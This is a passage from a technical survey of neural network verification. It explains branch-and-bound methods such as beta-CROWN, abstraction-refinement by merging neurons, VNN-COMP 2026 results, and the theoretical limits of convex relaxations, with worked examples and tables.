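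For images, verifiers split on the neurons instead of the input. One case assumes that a neuron is active and the other that it is inactive, so the neuron is linear in both. This splitting must end because the network has a finite number of neurons. Input splitting can continue forever if the network only just satisfies the property, much as a CEGAR verifier can refine a hybrid system forever.

The order of the splits greatly affects the number of cases. A widely used rule called BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's most promising candidates, computes the bounds each would give, and picks the best. It takes more time per split but usually needs fewer splits.

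### How β-CROWN uses a neuron split

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that splitting a neuron into active and inactive cases may not by itself tighten linear bounds, because backward substitution ends with a minimum or maximum over the whole input box, including inputs that the split has ruled out.

This happens in the example if the verifier assumes that b is inactive. Then x < 0.5 and b = 0, which leaves y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75. But the verifier still maximises over all x from −1 to 1, so the bound is 1.5, which is worse than the 1.125 it had before the split.

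Wang and colleagues solve this with β-CROWN, which adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In this case 0.5 − x is positive, so adding β(0.5 − x) to the right-hand side can only raise it, and the bound remains valid:

y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 + β(0.5 − x)

For inputs above 0.5, which the split excludes, the added term is negative and lowers the bound. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 1.125 again. The remaining excess comes from the range of a, which the verifier computed before the split. If it recomputes that range for x < 0.5, the upper end falls from 1.5 to 1, and β = 2/3 gives a bound of exactly 1. In deep networks, β-CROWN uses splits in earlier layers to tighten the ranges of later neurons, and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

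The multipliers also reveal cases that can't occur. If a is inactive then x < −0.5, and if b is active then x ≥ 0.5, so the two can't happen together. Without multipliers, the verifier gets y = 0.5 − x in this case and a bound of 1.5, at x = −1. Both neurons are already linear, so it has nothing left to split and can never finish the proof. Xu and colleagues called a linear-program solver to detect such contradictions. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ for the two assumptions, the bound is

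y ≤ 0.5 − x + β₁(−x − 0.5) + β₂(x − 0.5)

Setting β₂ = 1 + β₁ reduces this to y ≤ −β₁. The verifier can increase β₁ indefinitely, which lowers the bound without limit and shows that no input satisfies both assumptions. β-CROWN with branch and bound is therefore complete as well as sound, without a separate solver.

### Why graphics processors help

Computing linear bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. Every case needs the same operations on different numbers, so a GPU can process many cases at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues report processing tens of thousands at a time. Linear-program solvers are hard to run in parallel this way.

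Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 problems for a small network that classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories. A verifier using BaBSR with linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches per problem, and exceeded the one-hour limit on 36% of them. β-CROWN with FSB averaged 118 seconds and about 208,000 branches, and exceeded the limit on 3%. Some of the difference arises because the older BaBSR verifier ran on ordinary processors and used a simpler branching rule.

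Splitting the problem into more cases can greatly increase what a verifier proves. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, linear bounds with fixed slopes and no splitting proved that 15.8% of the test images keep their correct classification under every allowed change. β-CROWN with splitting proved this for 72.7%. The true figure can't exceed 73.2%, because attacks found a misclassification for the rest. β-CROWN took an average of 7 seconds per image. The method without splitting took 3 seconds, even though it ran on an ordinary processor.

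### Is branch and bound a form of CEGAR?

Like CEGAR, branch and bound starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only where the proof fails. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the method as splitting a problem only when a "false alarm" (a spurious counterexample) arises.

CEGAR and branch and bound differ mainly in how they select where to add detail. CEGAR refines the abstraction at the step where the replay fails, while branch and bound usually selects splits by estimating how much each would improve the bound, without examining any particular counterexample. It typically searches for real counterexamples with a separate gradient-based attack, whose failures don't influence the next split. CEGAR, as Clarke and colleagues designed it, also refines a single abstraction of the whole system, while branch and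 bound creates separate cases and can refine each differently.

In the two-neuron network, a counterexample could help choose which neuron to split. Suppose we want to prove y < 1.1, but the linear bound is 1.125. In the relaxed network, where lines replace the ReLUs, y can reach 1.125 at x = 0.5, but the real value there is 1. The whole error comes from a, because its upper line gives 1.125 instead of 1, while the lower line for b is exact at that point. This suggests splitting on a, which is enough to prove the bound. If a is inactive, y is at most 0. If a is active, then y ≤ x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5), which equals 1 when α = 1.

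Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, turned this idea into a branching rule called DRG, for directional relaxation gap. They added it to α,β-CROWN. When a lower bound w·x + c on the safety margin fails to prove the property, their verifier takes the input x* that minimises it, which is a corner of the input box. It then runs the real network on x*. If the output violates the property, the verifier returns "falsified". If not, x* is a spurious counterexample, and the verifier gives each unstable neuron the score

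|A| × (upper line at x* − real ReLU value at x*)

where A is the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound. It splits on the neuron with the highest score. The score counts only neurons with a negative coefficient, for which the bound uses the upper line. Neurons with a positive coefficient use the lower line, and the verifier can often reduce their error by adjusting α. The upper line has no such freedom, so only a split can improve it.

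Li, Song and Li illustrate the score with two neurons that have equal coefficients. One has inputs between −2 and 18, the other between −4 and 4. If their inputs at x* are 8 and 0, the upper line is too high by 1 for the wide neuron and by 2 for the narrow one. The narrow neuron is therefore the better one to split, although a rule based on width would choose the wide one.

They compared DRG with BaBSR and FSB on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time per problem.

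| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG was the fastest rule only on the Deep network, where most problems needed no splitting and a few hard ones raised BaBSR's average. On the Wide network, DRG was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, but it needed so many branches on some hard ones that its average was worse than BaBSR's. FSB, which tests candidate splits instead of analysing a counterexample, needed the fewest branches on all four networks.

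Li, Song and Li also changed parts of the score to find out which ones matter. Measuring the error at the centre of the input box instead of at x* raised the mean number of branches from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. Replacing the coefficients A with ordinary gradients of the real network raised the mean on the Deep network far more, from 8 to about 311,000. Counting the lower-line errors as well raised the average from 578 branches to 43,855 on the Base problems that both versions solved. So the counterexample helps, but using the relaxed network's coefficients and ignoring errors that better slopes can fix help more.

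Part of the reason may be that x* is only a convenient approximation to the worst point of the relaxed network. In the two-neuron example, the corners of the input box are x = −1 and x = 1, and the upper line for a is exact at both. The score would be zero for both neurons, even though the relaxed network's error at x = 0.5 clearly comes from a. A linear program could find that point, but Li, Song and Li rejected this option because solving one for each of thousands of cases would remove the GPU's speed advantage.

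## Does merging neurons and splitting them again speed up verification?

Merging neurons has made some older verifiers faster, but the merged network is often so inaccurate that the verifier has to undo most of the merging. The methods in the previous section leave the network intact and approximate its calculations. Elboher and colleagues instead applied CEGAR to the network. Their verifier merges neurons to get a smaller network, tries to prove the property on it, and splits merged neurons again when a counterexample is spurious.

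### How to merge neurons safely

The method assumes that the network has one output y and that the property is an upper limit, y ≤ c. Adding a few neurons turns many other properties into this form. The merged network must give at least as high an output as the original for every permitted input, so if the merged network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's.

Merging any two neurons would not guarantee this, because raising one neuron's value may raise the output while raising another's lowers it. The verifier therefore sorts the neurons first:

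1. It replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Working backwards from the output, it splits each copy again so that every neuron is either increasing (raising its value pushes the output up) or decreasing (raising its value pushes the output down).
3. It merges neurons of the same kind within a layer. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old ones for increasing neurons and the smaller for decreasing neurons.
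4. It runs the CEGAR loop with an ordinary verifier, starting from the merged network and splitting a merged neuron at each refinement.

Steps 1 and 2 can make the network four times as large without changing its output, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become 1,200. Merging as far as possible then leaves at most four neurons per layer, one of each kind.

When two increasing neurons j and k merge into t, the new weights are

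w̄(p, t) = max(w(p, j), w(p, k)) and w̄(t, q) = w(j, q) + w(k, q)

for every neuron p in the layer before and q in the layer after.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example with one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons, ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x). The output is

y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) = 34x

which ranges from 680 to 714. Both neurons are increasing and have positive outgoing weights, so the verifier can merge them. The new incoming weight is max(10, 1) = 10 and the new outgoing weight is 3 + 4 = 7, which gives

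ȳ = 7·ReLU(10x) = 70x

Because x is positive, this is never less than 34x, and it ranges from 1,400 to 1,470. The merged network is enough to prove that y stays below 1,500, but not below 800.

The rule is sound only if the values entering the layer can't be negative. This is always true after a ReLU layer, but not necessarily at the network's inputs. In the earlier network y = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x), the incoming weights are 1 and −1, so merging would give 3·max(0, x). At x = −1 this equals 0, but the real output is 2. A verifier can avoid the problem by measuring each input from its lowest permitted value and adjusting the biases.

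The verifier chooses which neuron to split off by comparing the original and merged networks on the spurious counterexample. For each neuron, it multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, then picks the neuron with the largest product. Suppose ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) have merged into ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), and the counterexample is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The three neurons output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. For the weight on x₁, the products are 3·3 = 9, 0 and 2·2 = 4, so the verifier splits off the first neuron.

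### Mixed results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues added their method to Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, and compared it with Marabou alone. On 90 queries about ACAS Xu advisories, each with a 20-hour limit, the version with merging solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On the queries that both solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

Elboher and colleagues also ran 900 robustness queries to check whether a small change to the input could make the second-best advisory overtake the best one. Marabou solved 805 of them with merging and 893 without it. The median time with merging on those 805 was 0.026 seconds, against 15 seconds for Marabou alone. The researchers had chosen inputs for which the best advisory was far ahead, so a very coarse network was often enough to answer the query. When it wasn't, the repeated refinement could take longer than verifying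 the original network once.

Including inputs and outputs, the final networks averaged 104 neurons in the robustness queries and 385 in the first set of queries, compared with 310 in the original network. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the networks in the first set were still easier to verify, despite being larger on average, because many neurons remained merged.

### When refinement rebuilds the network

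The example from Cohen and colleagues shows how the method typically fails. To prove that y stays below 800, the verifier checks the merged network first and finds the counterexample x = 20, where the merged network outputs 1,400 but the original outputs 680. It then splits the only merged neuron, which restores the original network, so all the work on the merged network was wasted.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Abstraction and Refinement*. They ran 900 robustness queries on the ACAS Xu networks at each of four limits on the input change, allowing up to an hour for each query. The table compares their tool, NARv, with two versions of the 2019 method. One version merges as far as possible at the start, while the other stops merging once a sampled input violates the property. The brackets show the average number of hidden neurons in the final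 network, for queries the tool solved. The original network has 300.

| Largest input change | NARv | 2019 method, full merging | 2019 method, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 (271) | 884 (828) | 892 (860) |
| 0.02 | 881 (210) | 731 (824) | 815 (882) |
| 0.03 | 893 (212) | 368 (784) | 497 (887) |
| 0.04 | 886 (229) | 233 (684) | 327 (884) |

Both versions of the 2019 method finished with networks two to three times as large as the original. Liu and colleagues blame the preparation step, which quadruples the size of the network before merging starts. NARv sorts neurons only into increasing and decreasing, so its preparation step at most doubles the size.

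NARv can also freeze a neuron, which means replacing an increasing neuron with its upper bound or a decreasing one with its lower bound. This works well in the example above. The second neuron, ReLU(x), is at most 21, so freezing it gives

y ≤ 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·21 = 30x + 84

which is at most 714. One remaining neuron is enough to prove that y stays below 800, whereas merging the two neurons failed. At each step NARv estimates whether merging or freezing would lose less accuracy.

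On a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, NARv with Marabou solved 95 of 100 robustness queries within ten hours each, while Marabou alone solved 69. On a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons, NARv with Marabou solved 34 of 48 queries, compared with 16 for Marabou alone. It was slower than Marabou alone on the easiest digit queries, averaging 100 seconds instead of 60. NARv gets its bounds for freezing from ReluVal, an abstract interpretation tool, so part of its advantage comes from the methods in the previous section.

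### Cutting connections and tightening the property

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-ABS, a tool that removes neurons instead of merging them. In a convolutional network, each neuron in the early layers depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. CNN-ABS computes bounds for the neurons in one of these layers, cuts their incoming connections and lets each neuron take any value within its bounds. It then removes earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. If a counterexample is spurious, CNN-ABS reconnects some of the neurons.

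Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-ABS on 900 robustness queries for three digit classifiers with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. It solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone and took 15.7% less time on average on the queries both solved. It did best on safe queries, which it often proved on a small network. When a real counterexample existed, it often had to restore the whole network before finding one. The researchers concluded that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective. Their rules for choosing which neurons to reconnect use the layout of the layer or the neurons' values on ordinary images, not the spurious counterexample. The choice of rule made little difference.

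Cohen and colleagues' tool, CEGARETTE, changes the property as well as the network. Merging raises the output, so the verifier can raise the output limit by the least that merging must have added. In the example, the merged output is at least 1,400 and the original output is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 and the limit rises from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

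However, the bound of 714 already proves that y stays below 800, without the merged network. The same is true whenever a raised limit leads to a proof. Let l be the lower bound on the merged network's output and u the upper bound on the original's, so that the new limit is c + l − u. If the merged output never exceeds this limit, then

l ≤ c + l − u, and therefore u ≤ c

So the bound u would have been enough by itself. Raising the limit can still help the verifier find a real counterexample sooner by ruling out some spurious ones.

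On ACAS Xu and three small digit classifiers, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries and timed out on 532, while the 2019 method finished 1,618 and timed out on 1,506. Tighter bounds probably explain much of this gain. With simple interval bounds, CEGARETTE finished 397 of the ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the 2019 method, and with tighter symbolic bounds it finished 851. On one of the digit classifiers, CEGARETTE finished fewer queries than the 2019 method, 529 compared with 595.

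### Replacing neurons with intervals

After these tools, which date from 2019 to 2022, *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) introduced a simpler approach in CORA, the zonotope-based verifier from the previous section. The method looks for groups of neurons with similar values that barely change over the given input set, removes them, and adds the range of their contributions to the next layer's biases. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 20 and 21, so the output becomes 30x plus an interval from 80 to 84. This is like freezing, but it keeps both ends of the range. The verifier therefore doesn't have to sort or copy neurons first, and the method also works for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

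CORA starts with a heavily reduced network and keeps more neurons if the proof fails, without using a counterexample to choose them. On three networks that classify digits, 5% to 15% of the neurons remained on average, and CORA could still verify all the test images. For a convolutional network, also compressing similar neighbouring pixels cut the average time from 4.59 seconds to 0.78. The gain on ACAS Xu was smaller. On the one property that Ladner and Althoff report, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 seconds to 4.21.

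In ReLU networks, most of the neurons that CORA removes are always inactive, so removing them loses nothing. Merging neurons whose values differ more brings little benefit. On one network with six layers of 200 neurons, Ladner and Althoff raised the permitted difference between merged values from 0.0001 to 0.1. The share of neurons remaining fell only from 56% to 55%, while the share of images they could verify fell from 100% to 76%. Since branch and bound never splits always-inactive neurons, removing them makes each bound faster to compute but doesn't reduce the number of cases.

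### What the leading verifiers use

The leading entrants in the neural network verification competitions appear to rely on branch and bound instead of merging neurons. Ladner and Althoff note that all the top-ranked tools in 2023 used branch and bound. CORA has also competed, but merging is only an optional addition to it.

One reason, according to Cohen and colleagues, is that a small merged network produces spurious counterexamples, while an accurate one is nearly as slow to verify as the original. Other ways of shrinking networks have the same problem. According to Ladner and Althoff, a method that clusters similar neurons has to keep 80% to 90% of them to guarantee a bound on the error. Another method can shrink an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons, but its output ranges then extend as far as 10¹⁷, too wide to be useful for a proof.

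The reported speed-ups also depend on the baseline. The experiments from 2019 to 2022 compared merging with Marabou, Planet (another verifier of the same generation) or earlier merging tools, and Ladner and Althoff compared CORA with and without reduction. None of these experiments tested whether merging would speed up a GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN. Merging could in principle be combined with such a verifier, since a network that CORA has reduced for one input set remains valid for every subset of that set. Ladner and Althoff used this property in their ACAS Xu test by reducing the network once and then splitting the input set.

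### Explanations and checkable proofs

Merging may be more useful for tasks that need many related proofs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses CORA's reduction to explain classifications. An explanation here is a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees the same classification even if the other pixels change within a given limit. To find a set with no unnecessary pixels, the verifier tries to drop each pixel in turn, using one query per pixel. If a set guarantees the classification in the reduced network, it also does so in the original, so the verifier can drop many pixels quickly using the reduced network and use larger networks only for the rest. The paper reports smaller explanations in less time than earlier verification-based methods.

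Another use of abstraction is to make a verifier's answer easier to check. Verifiers can contain programming errors, so some, including a version of Marabou, output a proof that an independent program can check. These proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose splitting the proof in two. Marabou would prove that the reduced network is safe, and a second proof would show, layer by layer, that the reduced network's outputs include every output of the original.

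The second part needs only simple arithmetic. In the 2025 paper's example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. The checker multiplies each range by its weight, adds the results and confirms that the next layer's bias has gained the interval [−0.55, −0.45]. The complete proof should be shorter because the reduced network has fewer neurons, but the paper presents a design and leaves the implementation and measurements to future work.

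## How large a network can be verified on its own, and what sets the limit?

The largest network in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters. In July 2026 the best verifier proved all 18 of the competition's properties for that network, yet only two of the 13 verifiers proved any property of a network with 275 parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable neurons, those that can be either active or inactive on the given inputs, is a better one, and it depends on the property, the training and the network's size.

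### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. The average limit per problem ranges from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an hour for the Collins Aerospace benchmark. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with settings that the tool's developers choose.

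The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark (10 for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one) and scale the totals so that the best tool scores 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for form the regular track, and the others form an extended track with its own ranking.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows the top six tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth. The last column includes counterexamples that the organisers rejected as well as false proofs.

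| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proved | Falsified | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. It also won the extended track, which had six benchmarks, with Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. Its developers had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and they won again in 2025 and 2026. Almost all of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve concern image recognition, where thousands of inputs can change at once.

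SuperSimple is a basic tool that the organisers use as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases, yet it solved 46% of the problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mostly with proofs.

In 2025, seven verification tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in the regular track, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026. On networks that run parts of databases and video streaming, PyRAT solved 40 of 194 problems in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The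 comparisons between years are rough because the problems in many benchmarks changed.

An overall ranking also hides differences between the tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers tend to solve different problems, rather than one outperforming the rest. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. In 2026 nnenum came eleventh overall but solved every problem about predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts.

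### Why parameter count misleads

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on six benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Falsified | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | A photograph keeps its class when one or more pixels change | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number | 20 | 12 | 100% |
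| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | A photograph keeps its class when all pixels change slightly | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | A sign keeps its class when all pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten original properties | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A drone controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 100% |

VGGNet-16 is an image classifier, and about 103 million of its parameters are the weights leading into a single layer of 4,096 neurons. Each weight adds a multiplication to the verifier's work, which a GPU does quickly, but an unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check. A layer with many weights and few neurons therefore adds far more to the parameter count than to the difficulty of verification.

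The limit also depends on the property being verified. The properties for VGGNet-16 range from a change to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so a single pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others keep their values, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them. The effect spreads to more neurons in later layers.

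The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the inputs works well. The 275-parameter drone controller also has few inputs, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Most tools probably failed because these properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible states instead of a small neighbourhood of one point. By comparison, four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties for VGGNet-16.

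A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built it by taking existing problems and rewriting the networks so that stable neurons become unstable, while every output stays the same. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is active, so its output is simply z. But for every z,

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

so two neurons can replace the original one, and each of them can be active or inactive. The function hasn't changed, but the verifier now has two neurons to approximate or split. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter problems, which include some of the original networks. PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

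Training also affects how many neurons are unstable. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method that rewards a network for properties that interval bounds can prove. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each image. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. Each network was trained for the change shown, which is given as a fraction of the full 255-step brightness range.

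| Largest pixel change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

For a fixed network, a larger input region makes more neurons unstable. Here, however, verification timed out less often on the networks with the larger region, probably because training for a larger change leaves fewer unstable neurons. That training also greatly reduces accuracy. The wide network for 2/255 classifies more images correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved fewer of its answers robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could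 not show it within the time limit.

The kinds of operations a network uses also affect how hard it is to verify. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can flip its output between the two. No tool proved any property of these networks in 2025 or 2026, although α,β-CROWN found many counterexamples. Two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each also remain difficult, and α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of their properties.

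These percentages depend on which problems each benchmark includes, so they don't measure the share of all useful properties that a verifier can prove. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes them harder than a random sample. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems in Kaulen's competition benchmark, which included 18 on which it had already timed out.

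### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and solving it means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. Nobody knows a method that solves all such formulas quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

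Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The translation can work like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Each clause gets one ReLU. For the clause above, let s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃. The value c = 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is then 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if all three are false.
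3. The first output adds up the m clauses: y₁ = c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1). No c can exceed 1, so y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. The second output adds up ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all variables. Each of these terms is 0 when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Verification is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, because a verifier that could always find such an input or rule it out quickly could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

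The problem is also in the class NP, because once the right state is given for every ReLU, the network becomes linear and a linear program can quickly find a counterexample that fits those states.

Manino's formulas have up to 100 variables, which allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false. Four tools still solved all 100 problems in 2026, in less than two minutes each. NNV found solutions for all 50 formulas that have one but proved none of the other 50 unsolvable, which requires ruling out every combination.

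### Why tighter shapes do not remove the need to split

Verifiers use splitting because they cannot always calculate exact bounds without it. They enclose the points a network can reach in a convex shape, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Computers can quickly find the highest value of a linear expression over a convex shape with flat sides. However, the shape must also include every point between two reachable points, even those the network cannot reach.

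Interval arithmetic has the most obvious limits. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), it gives an upper bound of 1 + w on an input piece of width w where the output is exactly 1, so splitting the input into finitely many pieces cannot prove y ≤ 1.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines whether tighter relaxations share the limits of intervals. A convex relaxation is a convex shape that replaces part of a network. For piecewise linear functions of one input, the paper finds no fundamental barrier. An engineer can always write such a function as a network that some relaxation bounds exactly. Functions of two inputs are different, and the maximum of two numbers is enough to show why. On inputs between 0 and 1,

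max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + r, with r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The tightest convex shape for a single ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, this line gives r ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Writing the function as a different network doesn't make the bounds exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. This is an instance of the single-neuron convex barrier, which Salman and colleagues described in 2019. The barrier applies to any method that relaxes each neuron separately and doesn't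 split, including plain CROWN and linear programs built from triangles.

Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons together. In this example, such a relaxation can include the constraint r ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound x₂ + r ≤ 1. This raised the hope that relaxing enough neurons together would always give exact bounds.

Mao and colleagues proved that it doesn't. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and the hidden values

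u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

Further layers compute the output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network can reach u = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2), but when both values are positive they add up to at most 1. The smallest possible output is therefore 1.

A convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0, so even the tightest convex shape for each layer gives a lower bound no higher than 0. Splitting on both neurons solves the problem because, once the verifier fixes their states, the reachable values form a triangle, a line segment or a single point, all of which are convex.

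The general theorem assumes a relaxation that encloses each layer as tightly as a convex shape allows, without splitting. For any such relaxation, any input region and any size of error, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation's error is at least that large. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

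They also found two ways around the barrier. The first is to add suitable ReLUs to the network without changing its function, after which a multi-neuron relaxation can give exact bounds. The number of extra ReLUs grows only polynomially. Single-neuron relaxations can't achieve this even with a rewritten network. The second is to split the input region into convex pieces. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones, but they take much more computation per piece, so the proof isn't always faster.

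### What the limits mean for trained networks

These results concern whole classes of networks. NP-completeness means that no verifier is fast on all ReLU networks unless every NP problem has a fast solution, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. The proofs use networks that encode puzzles or have their lowest outputs exactly where a convex shape must include values the network can't reach, and ordinary training isn't designed to produce such networks.

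A proof also rarely needs an exact bound. In the example from Mao and colleagues, a lower bound of 0 is off by 1 but still proves that the output never falls below −0.5. On a 2026 malware-detection benchmark, where the margins were wide enough for loose bounds, SuperSimple proved 120 properties without splitting, while α,β-CROWN proved 121.

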